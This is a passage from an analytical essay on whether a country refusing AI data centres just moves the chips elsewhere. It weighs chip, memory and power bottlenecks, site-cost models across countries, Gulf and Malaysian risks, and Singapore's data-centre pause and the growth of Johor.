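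That competition gives AI companies some room to get more chips without a new fab. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would need about 2 GW, more than Walker estimates for all of Australia's existing data centres. So the supply of AI chips isn't completely fixed even within a year, and the elasticity in the earlier formula is above zero. The elasticity may shrink in 2027, when only 14 percent of 3-nanometre wafers will go to phones and other products, leaving fewer to move to AI. The extra logic chips would also be unusable without enough memory.

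The shortage of chip packaging has eased. TechSoda cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20 percent in early 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year. Outside forecasts of packaging capacity differ. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Epoch expects 90,000 to 110,000.

The supply of memory has tightened. Chiam and colleagues report that ordinary memory has become so expensive that makers earn about as much from it as from HBM, or more, so they have less reason to switch to HBM. Nvidia has responded by buying years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion at the end of October, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion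 as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). SK Hynix has warned that memory could stay short until 2030. It benefits if customers believe this, because it sells memory on long contracts, but Nvidia's orders suggest that at least one well-informed customer also expects a long shortage.

### What chipmakers and their customers say about power

In early November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that he had chips in stock he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with electricity ready. When electricity is the limit, refusing data centres pushes little AI to other countries.

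Ten weeks later, Wei said the reverse. He told investors he had asked cloud companies about power. They replied that they had been working on it for five or six years and, in his words, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He added that he had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

Part of Wei's January evidence came second-hand from cloud companies, which had an interest in getting more chips. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said they were coming to him directly to ask for capacity. Customers like these won't dwell on a shortage of places to put the chips. But TSMC has a good reason to find out the truth, since its fabs would sit idle if its customers were wrong. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and that careless investment would be a disaster.

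By October, TSMC had raised that budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and had sent its own staff to inspect data-centre construction and power supplies in the United States. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports that the company had so far found no reason to slow down. These inspections are better evidence than the January conversations, although TSMC has published only its conclusion. Reports of the same call differ on what comes next. In Korea, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. In China, 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that Wei called the gap large but could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

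Others still see electricity as the limit. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) relays a warning from LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, that waiting times for power transformers in the United States stretch as far as 2029, and that only about 5 GW of 16 GW of announced data centres were under construction. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, expects electricity to hold back the United States whatever happens to its chip supply, though she also lists chip factories, chip packaging and memory as bottlenecks.

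Chip sales are still growing very fast, according to the latest financial results. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, up 41 percent in a year, and that its profit was a record. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about twice as much as a year before, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its finance chief and interim head, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply. Buyers would probably not keep doubling their spending if most of the chips were going into storage. But these are worldwide totals, which might not visibly change if a few companies were short of power.

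### Signs that would settle it

Executives' statements are poor evidence of whether chips or electricity limit the build-out, since most executives are selling something or reassuring shareholders. Some signs don't depend on their word, but these are useful only if someone collects them.

| Sign | If chips are scarcer | If powered sites are scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Buyers install chips soon after delivery | Chips pile up in buyers' warehouses |
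| Powered buildings | Some stand empty until chips arrive | Chips fill each one as soon as it opens |
| Prices | Chip prices rise, and owners keep old chips running | Rents for powered space rise, and owners replace old chips to save power |
| Delivery times | Chips are the last thing to arrive | Grid connections or transformers are the last thing to arrive |

The most recent evidence on storage points towards a shortage of chips. Nvidia said in November 2026 that its largest customers had brought their Vera Rubin systems into use in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation. That would be hard unless the buildings were already ready. However, this is a seller's account of its best customers, and it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

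Chips can also sit in stock for reasons other than a shortage of electricity. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch treats most of this as stock on its way to customers. But it also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an older model, in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once the United States approved exports. If so, Nvidia was waiting for an export licence, and more electricity would not have let it sell those chips sooner.

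There seems to be no public count of empty powered buildings, only of late ones. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that builders had started only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. That report and Hoffman's figure of 5 GW out of 16 are weak evidence for a shortage of sites, because both compare construction with announcements, and companies can announce as much as they like. Whether sites are short depends on how construction compares with the supply of chips. If chipmakers can supply only enough chips to fill 4 GW, then 5 GW is enough and the other 11 GW would have stood empty anyway. If they can supply enough for 10 GW, half the chips will have no site to run in.

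Chiam and colleagues reported in March that the cost of renting Nvidia chips at short notice kept rising, even for Hoppers, which are almost two generations old, and that every specialist cloud company they asked for a small cluster had sold out. This shows a shortage of compute, but not whether chips or electricity caused it. The hourly rent covers the chip, the building and the electricity, so it would rise whichever of them was scarce.

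Whether companies retire their old chips is better evidence of which shortage they face. A company short of power wants to unplug its Hoppers, because a newer chip does more work with the same electricity, while a company short of chips keeps them running. High rents for Hoppers fit a shortage of chips a little better, but the owners might also be keeping them because they can't get replacements to the site in time. Counts of retired chips and separate figures for the rent of powered space would help.

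Long delivery times alone don't show whether electricity limits the build-out either. A three-year wait for a transformer delays nothing if the company ordered it four years ago, but it could stop a company that decided to build last year. Wei's customers claimed to have ordered their power supplies roughly that early. So transformers can be scarce in general while the largest cloud companies have plenty of powered sites, and Nadella's complaint need not contradict Wei's account. Microsoft may have planned worse than its rivals, or had too few buildings where it needed them.

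Nvidia's own spending suggests that it worries about both. Besides its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers, it has given $105 billion of credit support to one data-centre campus in Ohio, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A chipmaker confident that its customers had sites to spare would have less reason to guarantee one. (It might also do so to win OpenAI's business from a competitor.)

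The evidence from autumn 2026 favours Egan's view that chips are scarcer worldwide than sites, though much of it comes from chipmakers. If she is right, most of the chips a small country refused would soon be running elsewhere.

Nvidia's pricing also strengthens her case. The company has absorbed higher costs to honour existing orders at the agreed price. This resembles the sold-out market described earlier, where the leakage rate is 1. Nvidia plans to revise its prices in its next financial year, which begins in late January 2027. If prices rise enough to eliminate the queue, leakage will again depend on how buyers and chipmakers respond to price, and could fall somewhat.

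### The year a data centre would have opened

A data centre that a government refuses in 2026 might have opened in 2028 or 2029, so the scarcest input at that time is the one that counts, though most arguments are about the scarcest input today. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026. Wei hopes that the gap will narrow in 2028 and 2029, when this year's investment starts to produce chips in quantity. If it does, powered sites could become the scarcer input around the time the refused data centre would have opened, and the refusal would then remove more compute than it would today.

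Chips could also stay scarce, because demand for compute keeps growing or because the supply of memory chips takes longer to catch up than that of logic chips. TSMC said in July that it saw no bottleneck to its expansion, but in October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight. Egan's phrase "the next few years" covers the period for which the evidence is best, but that period includes much less of the life of a data centre that hasn't been built yet. To defend a high leakage rate for a campus opening in 2029, she would need a forecast of the availability of chips and sites in that year.

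Chips and electricity also affect each other. TSMC looks at data-centre construction and power supplies before deciding how many fabs to build. If many countries refuse data centres and TSMC's inspectors report problems with construction or power, it may build fewer fabs, even if Nvidia's prices haven't fallen. But its inspectors are in the United States, where it expects much of the demand, so one refusal in Australia is unlikely to change its plans, while a national halt in the United States might well do so.

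Whether chips or electricity limit the build-out can differ by region, even in the same year. A cloud company with spare buildings in Texas and none in Ireland is short of sites in Ireland, unless it can serve the same users from Texas.

### Who owns the chips

When a data centre is refused, where its chips go instead depends a good deal on who bought them. Nvidia now reports data-centre revenue from hyperscalers (the few giant cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) separately from its other data-centre revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. These customers' spending almost tripled in a year, and their share rose from about 31 to 44 percent.

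Nvidia's figures leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Both companies use their chips mainly in their own data centres, although Google also supplies TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. The giant cloud companies therefore probably have a larger share of all AI chips than of Nvidia's sales.

A hyperscaler has data centres in many countries, so if a government refuses it a site, it can send the chips to another country. A smaller cloud company may have only a few sites, and if it loses one, it might cancel its order, leaving the chips to go to a buyer it doesn't know. As smaller companies buy a larger share of chips, those meant for a refused site become a little more likely to go to a different company, which makes it harder to predict how refusal changes the risk per chip.

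Cloud companies buy chips partly to rent them to AI labs. Nvidia has signed $32 billion of agreements with specialist cloud companies under which it earns a share of the rent as well as the price of the hardware. If a country refuses one of these companies a data centre, the AI lab that was going to rent it may rent from another cloud company instead. Sales figures can't show this move because the lab isn't recorded as a buyer.

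### China's separate supply

US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, the country people often have in mind when they worry about AI development moving to places with weaker safeguards. For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion without assuming any from data-centre computing in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If a lab cancels a site in New South Wales, its Rubin chips can go to Texas or Japan, but they can't legally go to Shanghai without US approval. In the leakage formula, "the rest of the world" therefore mainly means the countries that can buy the same chips.

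China also makes its own AI chips. Rostoum cites Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. She adds that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Neither figure measures actual production. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's figure is a target. Rostoum also judges that Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's for training the most advanced models, so the number of chips overstates China's share of the world's compute.

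Refusing a data centre in Australia would hardly change Huawei's output. China is limited by its access to advanced chips and the means of making them, and refusing data centres in other countries doesn't ease that limit.

The separation isn't complete, because the two markets share some suppliers. Epoch found that in the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four big American designers or was unaccounted for. This is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US controls. Nvidia also turned to Amkor to package H200s for China when it expected export licences. Each H200 for a Chinese buyer uses memory that could have gone into a chip for someone else, so cancelled orders elsewhere could free up some parts for China. The amount depends far more on what the US government licenses than on how many data centres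 Australia accepts.

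## Where companies build when one country says no

Egan warned that the chips Australia refuses would go to less careful countries, but she gave no evidence about which countries companies would choose. Researchers have since estimated where new AI compute is going, and two groups published models in 2026 of the best places for new data centres. Their results point mainly to rich democracies, with the Persian Gulf as the important exception.

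### Where AI compute is now

In 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI compute, China had 14 percent and the European Union had less than 5 percent. These shares come from *The Compute Coalition*, a report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to the report, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation. All of Europe's publicly reported AI sites together seemed to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

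Shares like these go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, more than 70 percent of the compute in place in June 2026 was added after May 2025, the date of the American estimate.

Epoch AI has calculated newer figures from customs records and chip production data. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, Epoch found that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

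These figures change the earlier leakage calculation. At Synergy's estimate of 54 percent, the United States was much smaller than the very large host in the leakage table, and only a coalition could have matched that host. If the United States now takes 78 percent of new AI compute, it is larger than that host by itself. Under the same formula, the leakage rate for a small American cutback is then 0.52 if the elasticity of chip supply is 0.2, and 0.18 if it is 1.

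If a small country refused a data centre and the chips spread out in the same proportions as new compute in early 2026, nearly four fifths would go to the United States. However, the country that gets most new chips may not get the refused ones. If American sites fill up first, the refused chips will go to whichever country still has a powered site free. Lists of large sites can't settle which country that would be. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch was tracking more than 60 of the largest AI data centres in July 2026, three of them in China, and that they made up only about 27 percent of the world's AI compute.

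### A model of one data centre in ten countries

To find out what attracts builders to a country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a new 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed that a giant cloud company owns the data centre, pays for it from its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

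The costs in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model include chips, construction, cooling, electricity, maintenance, staff and tax. They assume that the owner earns $10 for each hour a GB200 is in use, and that the chips are in use 70 percent of the time. They also assume that the price falls as newer chips come out, that the owner replaces the chips every four years, and that the site reaches full capacity a year after it starts operating. They ran the model twice and averaged the results. In one run, the site used gas turbines or engines until a grid connection arrived, and in the other, the company waited for the grid.

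They add up the site's cash flows over twelve years and include a sum for what it is still worth at the end. Money that arrives later counts for less, by about 6 percent a year. In simplified form, the site's life-cycle value is

*V* = *C*₁/1.06 + *C*₂/1.06² + … + *C*₁₂/1.06¹² + 8*E*/1.06¹²,

where *C*₁ is the cash flow in the first year, and so on, and *E* is average yearly earnings before interest, tax and the falling value of the equipment. For the American site, *V* comes to about $10 billion. The table gives the loss from various changes.

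| Change to the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Servers face a 20 percent tariff, and buyers bear 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| A hot climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

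Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that how quickly a data centre can get power matters more than anything else a government can change. The price of electricity matters less than people expect, because electricity costs are less than 5 percent of a data centre's revenue in their main scenario. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building one, and companies pay about the same for them everywhere.

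The $543 million loss from a year's delay is close to what the 6 percent discount rate alone would produce. Money that arrives a year later is worth 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 percent, less, which for a $10 billion site is about $570 million. In the model, therefore, a late data centre earns the same income, only later. An AI lab could lose much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a lab with more compute can build better models sooner, then use them to win customers and advance its own research. The $543 million seems to leave this out. If Egan is right that the labs are in a great hurry, they would care about speed even more than the model implies.

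The conclusion about time also depends on which changes one compares. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American electricity. In the model, each 25 percent rise in the electricity price costs about $110 million, up to a doubling. If the same rate applies beyond that, a tripling would cost about $880 million, while the ten extra months that a British site takes would cost less than $543 million. Expensive power may therefore be a bigger handicap for Britain than slow construction.

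### How long a site takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure time to power from when a project has its permits and a plan for electricity. They estimate 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years.

The American figure has the best evidence. Twenty of the US projects that Epoch tracks had a known start date. Those that made their own power took an average of 13 months to start running, and those that used the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these numbers to 18 and 30 because queues for the grid have grown and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. They then averaged the two numbers.

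They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India comes mainly from two projects by one company, and the UAE's 22 months depends heavily on Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI that is still under construction. They also assume a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

These times exclude the search for a site and the early planning, which a company has to repeat if a government refuses it, so the full delay would be longer. However, someone in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers generally seek permits for several sites at once, and that specialist firms often prepare sites to sell to the big technology companies. A company with a second site almost ready might lose only a few months.

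Refusing a data centre can bring compute online sooner. If Germany refuses a site that would have taken 42 months, and the company builds in the United States in 24, the chips could start running 18 months earlier. But a company that chose Germany despite the wait probably had a reason, such as German customers or privacy rules that keep their data in the country, so it might not accept a US site as a substitute.

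### The next-best site

The UAE ranks first by life-cycle value, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects took nine months less, and would fall to fifth, behind India, if they took a year longer.

This second result shows how close the leading countries are. A year's delay lowers an American site's value by about 5.5 percent, so a site in Finland, Canada or India must be worth at least 94.5 percent as much as an American site without the delay. A site in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. The gap between first and fifth place is therefore at most about nine points. Expecting 5 percent more revenue in one country would raise a site's value there by almost as much, 8.5 percent.

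Such small gaps support Egan's first premise. A company loses little by moving from one leading country to another, so it will probably move if chips are scarce and another site is available. Her second premise looks weaker, because four of the top five countries are democracies. A company that leaves one of them can choose among the other three before considering the UAE.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who thank Egan for comments on the paper and the model, agree with her that a halt to construction would hand the field to authoritarian competitors. They fear that authoritarian governments would hide failures and suppress dissent, making catastrophic accidents more likely. Apart from the UAE, the countries this warning mainly applies to are not on their own list of good alternatives. But elections are only a rough guide to a country's AI safeguards. Finland and India are both democracies,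 and the ranking doesn't cover what either requires of AI labs.

The replacement site may be in the same country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the US builds data centres quickly partly because developers can choose friendly states, often far from big cities. If Virginia refuses a data centre and Texas accepts it, the state rules change but the same federal rules apply to the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also mention reports that some developers have turned to Belgium, where EU law also applies, because Germany's grid is crowded.

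The ranking is less useful for the very large campuses that Egan wants for Australia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the finances of a 1 GW site are similar to those of a 100 MW site, since most costs grow with the number of chips, but that on-site gas power works best for hundreds of megawatts and is difficult for several gigawatts. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out until the end of 2028. For a 5 GW campus, the slower grid estimate is probably more accurate, and far fewer than ten countries may be suitable.

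### Countries outside the model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Japan out of their ranking, which makes it harder to tell whether the next-best site is usually in a democracy. Including Norway and Japan might put more democracies near the top. Norway has plenty of renewable power, and Egan named Japan as a place where training might go, although new data centres around Tokyo wait more than five years for a grid connection.

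When a country refuses a data centre, US export rules largely prevent the chips meant for it from going to China instead, but Chinese companies can still use such chips in other countries. According to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has legal access to 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud company.

Malaysia is therefore the most serious omission for the leakage argument. New data centres there wait less than three years for a grid connection, compared with five to seven in the United Kingdom, and some chips may be sent on to China. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain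 the difference, though trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as officials classifying goods differently. Smuggling can also distort customs-based estimates of where the world's compute is.

If Australia refused a site and a Malaysian cloud company installed the chips instead and rented them to a Chinese lab, the outcome would be close to the one Egan fears. But Malaysia's share of the chips meant for refused sites could be anywhere from tiny to substantial, and the ten-country ranking can't narrow that range.

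### The Gulf

The Gulf states are the strongest case for the leakage argument. The UAE ranks first in the model. It has large state investment funds, and its government can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects before other customers. In the United States, a similar project has to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* credits the UAE with rapid progress but describes its AI regulation as immature and calls for stronger ethical safeguards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Gulf governments have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance.

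Although the UAE is the best place to build, a company refused elsewhere may not go there next. Companies that care about speed already have good reason to build in the UAE, so a refusal in Australia adds compute there only if the UAE has room for more data centres.

The Gulf's electricity supply could support some refused data centres, but not most of the world's AI. The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses about 8.8 TWh, so a 5 GW campus would need about 5 percent of the Gulf's 2023 output. That is a lot for one customer, but not impossible. AI data centres worldwide may need more than 100 GW by 2030, and at full load they would use more than the Gulf's entire 2023 output.

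War has also made the region riskier. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the military had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American forces. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The war disrupted Emirati ports that receive building materials, and it may make skilled workers harder to recruit.

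The ranking leaves out the war, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two further scenarios. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs apart from chips and other computing equipment rise by 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. A site in the UAE is then worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a long war, the delay is a year, building costs rise by 20 percent and insurance costs 1 percent. The UAE then falls to sixth, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

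These scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. That is five to ten times the rate in their scenarios. A company might insure only part of its site, and the price may have fallen since, as some other measures of financial risk in the region have. But cheap drones can damage expensive chips, and a company planning for 2029 has to guess whether insurers will still be worried by then.

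The Gulf is well placed to serve Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but it is too far from Australia or East Asia for services that need a very fast response. Training can be done far from users, so a refused training campus is more likely to move to the Gulf than a data centre that mostly handles queries from Australian users.

### If companies could build anywhere

The other 2026 model, *Moving bits instead of watts*, covers many more countries and starts from a different problem, the wait for grid connections. Published in October by researchers at universities in Hong Kong and Tianjin, it calculates where companies could instead build the data centres that would be waiting for a connection in 2030.

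The study started with the locations of 12,445 existing data-centre clusters. It estimated the cost of building in more than 4,000 regions, taking account of power, water, land and fibre-optic cables. It then searched 149 countries for the arrangement with the lowest combined total of the yearly cost of building and running the new sites and a penalty for each unit of capacity that still had no connection. It repeated the search for 36 combinations of AI growth and climate policy.

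The model assumes that a quarter of AI computing can move anywhere in the world and that 5 percent of all computing must stay close to its users. The rest can move only if an answer comes back within 100 milliseconds. Given the model's assumptions about cable routes and processing time, that limits the distance to about 7,900 kilometres, roughly as far as from Sydney to Tokyo. Abu Dhabi is too far from Sydney to qualify.

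Nearly 90 percent of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. If AI grows slowly, Canada receives 46.7 percent of the capacity that moves, Norway 17.8 percent, Sweden 4.9 percent and Finland 3.8 percent. Together, these four democracies receive almost three quarters. If AI grows fast, Canada's share drops to 29.3 percent as its best sites fill up. The Nordic countries also run short of space, and the Middle East receives more than 40 percent of the capacity that leaves European locations.

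Most of the capacity can go to Canada and the Nordic countries in the scenario where little has to move, but much more goes to the Middle East in the scenario where a great deal does. This matters for the leakage argument because refusals by many countries would probably have a similar effect. Each refusal adds to the capacity that has to move and may also rule out a good location.

Location also has a different value in the model. Building near the original location and generating power on site costs $17.70 per watt, excluding chips and servers, while moving cuts that to $9.60. For a 100 MW site, moving saves $810 million, more than Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the loss from a year's delay. The saving is so large partly because the alternative includes building a private power supply, often on expensive land. A company that could connect to the grid at the original location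 would save much less by moving.

Egan also argues that Australian solar and wind would displace dirtier power, and the results on emissions are relevant to this. Moving the delayed data centres cuts their yearly carbon dioxide emissions from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes, even after counting the electricity needed to send data over longer distances. Most of the reduction comes from moving American capacity to Canada, which has a cleaner grid. But emissions in the Middle East and North Africa rise by 29.4 million tonnes. Without knowing whether the chips would go to Canada or the Gulf, Egan can't be sure that refusing a data centre in Australia would mean dirtier power.

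The model has some serious gaps as a guide to what happens after a refusal. It leaves out energy security and data security, and it places some capacity in China despite the export controls on chips. It also places capacity wherever the total cost is lowest, as if one planner controlled every company. In practice, companies compete for sites, favour countries they know and sometimes accept higher costs to open sooner.

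Even so, the two scenarios help to show what Egan's second premise requires. Suppose that a share *w* of the reappearing compute goes to places that are *k* times as risky per unit as the country that refused it, and the rest goes to places that are just as careful. The refusal then raises the total risk only if

*L* × (1 + *w* × (*k* − 1)) > 1.

The earlier table gives a small host a leakage rate, *L*, of 0.83. At that rate, if a tenth of the compute goes to less careful places, those places have to be about three times as risky for the refusal to do harm. If 40 percent goes there, they need to be only about one and a half times as risky. A single refusal by a small country is probably closer to the first case. A wave of refusals across Europe and North America would be closer to the second, although it would also leave fewer available sites, which would lower *L*.

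## What happened after earlier bans and pauses

Costs and building times suggest where companies would go after a refusal, and earlier restrictions provide some evidence of where they went. Several governments have refused data centres, and China once shut down an industry that ran on specialised chips. The record is incomplete because no government seems to publish a list of the projects it refused and what became of them. Most of the restrictions also came from worries about electricity, land and water rather than AI.

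### Singapore and Johor

Bronwyn Cumbo conceded that a pause can send developers to less regulated markets, and gave Singapore as her example. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. It passed no law to do this. Developers found they could no longer get permits, and the government confirmed the policy only in late 2020, in a short statement to a newspaper, according to BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), a reprint from the trade magazine DCD. Singapore resumed approvals selectively in 2022.

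Singapore's capacity kept growing during the pause because buildings that already had approval went ahead. JLL, a property consultancy, lists three that opened in 2021, and Google's third Singaporean data centre followed in August 2022. The shortage of new buildings came later, around when sites approved in 2020 or 2021 would have opened.

Johor, the Malaysian state connected to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway, had almost no data centres early in Singapore's pause. It now has about as much data-centre capacity as Singapore.

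| Date | Singapore, capacity in use (MW) | Johor, capacity in use (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | about 1,000 (2021) | almost none (2020) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 397 |
| 2025 | 1,072 | 487 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,118 | 1,110 |

These numbers come from different counts. Singapore's 2021 figure is from its trade minister, quoted in Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), and the 1,400 MW is from the government's Economic Development Board, in *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The later figures for Singapore come from consultancies, which evidently count less capacity, so the fall after 2024 doesn't mean that data centres closed. Johor's figures for 2020 and 2024 are from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. The mid-2026 row is from the consultancy Knight Frank, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia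 Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

About 700 of Johor's 1,110 MW opened after 2024, at least two years after the pause ended. Companies that gave up on Singapore in 2021 and took a few years to find land and build would have produced a late surge like this. The worldwide rush for AI computing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would also have produced one, even if Singapore had never paused.

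According to the DCD feature, much of the early overflow from Singapore went to the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, where data centres already ran ordinary cloud services for banks and government. Johor's data centre industry grew rapidly afterwards, with much larger sites, many of them built specifically for AI. So the pause probably pushed cloud computing into Malaysia, but the AI boom probably accounts for more of Johor's data centres today.

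Singapore also never fully reopened. In August 2026 it provisionally awarded 200 MW to four companies, 50 MW each, out of more than 20 proposals. According to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), the winners promised to get at least half their power from green sources, use liquid cooling and efficient equipment, and do research with local partners. The listed commitments don't include testing AI models or reporting incidents. The rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). AMRO adds that Singapore's green conditions may suit some smaller operators but are less likely to pay off for the giant cloud companies.

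Malaysia had attractions of its own. AMRO mentions cheap electricity, plentiful water, few earthquakes and a position outside the rivalry between the United States and China. The government introduced tax breaks in 2022, and in 2023 the electricity utility began offering connections in about 12 months instead of 36 to 48. Being next door to a country that refuses data centres was evidently not enough, because the Indonesian island of Batam is also a short ferry ride from Singapore, yet the large AI data centre that Firmus Technologies wants to build there is still only a plan.

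Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "$35 billion beneficiary" of Singapore's pause, which probably overstates the pause's effect. Knight Frank counts another 8,542 MW of planned capacity in Johor. Singapore has about a twenty-sixth of Johor's land and was already short of power, so it could not have hosted most of that capacity even without the pause. Planned capacity is also a poor measure of computing. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) reported that supply had grown a hundredfold in five years, but most of it was unfinished, and some projects were still looking for land, power or permits. In 2025, Malaysia's data centres drew only 850 MW, about 55 percent of the 1,550 MW they had approval for, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*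 (2026).

Researchers could get better evidence from the August 2026 round, in which at least 17 proposals lost. They could follow each proposal to see whether the company builds elsewhere, where, and how much later. The share of the refused megawatts built elsewhere would measure the leakage rate, though only for one city and one year.

Johor's environmental rules were looser than Singapore's, and still are. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by dividing all the electricity it draws by the part that reaches the computing equipment. Johor now allows a ratio of up to 1.8, while Singapore's standard is 1.25. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment could therefore draw up to 180 MW in Johor, 44 percent more than the 125 MW allowed in Singapore. Johor has become stricter, though. It rejected about 30 percent of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators hadn't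 shown that they would use resources sustainably.

The move made less difference to AI safety, because neither country had a general AI law during the pause. Malaysia expects to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require testing, safety controls and human oversight for high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Until then, a developer that leaves Singapore for Johor avoids stricter energy standards but probably not much AI regulation.

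Who uses the chips is a more serious concern. Malaysia hosts data centres for American and Chinese companies, and Chai (2026) argues in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* that the usual lists of big cloud companies understate the Chinese presence because many Chinese firms rent space in other companies' buildings. If those tenants are counted, Chinese workloads may rival or exceed American ones. According to the DCD feature, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies had flown suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips there. In July 2025, Malaysia imposed controls on the export and transit of advanced AI chips (Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*). These controls can stop chips from leaving Malaysia, but they don't restrict who can rent them inside the country.

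Of these cases, this one comes closest to what Egan fears. But Chinese companies had their own reason to look for a neutral country with Nvidia chips, and would probably have done so even if Singapore had approved every application.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

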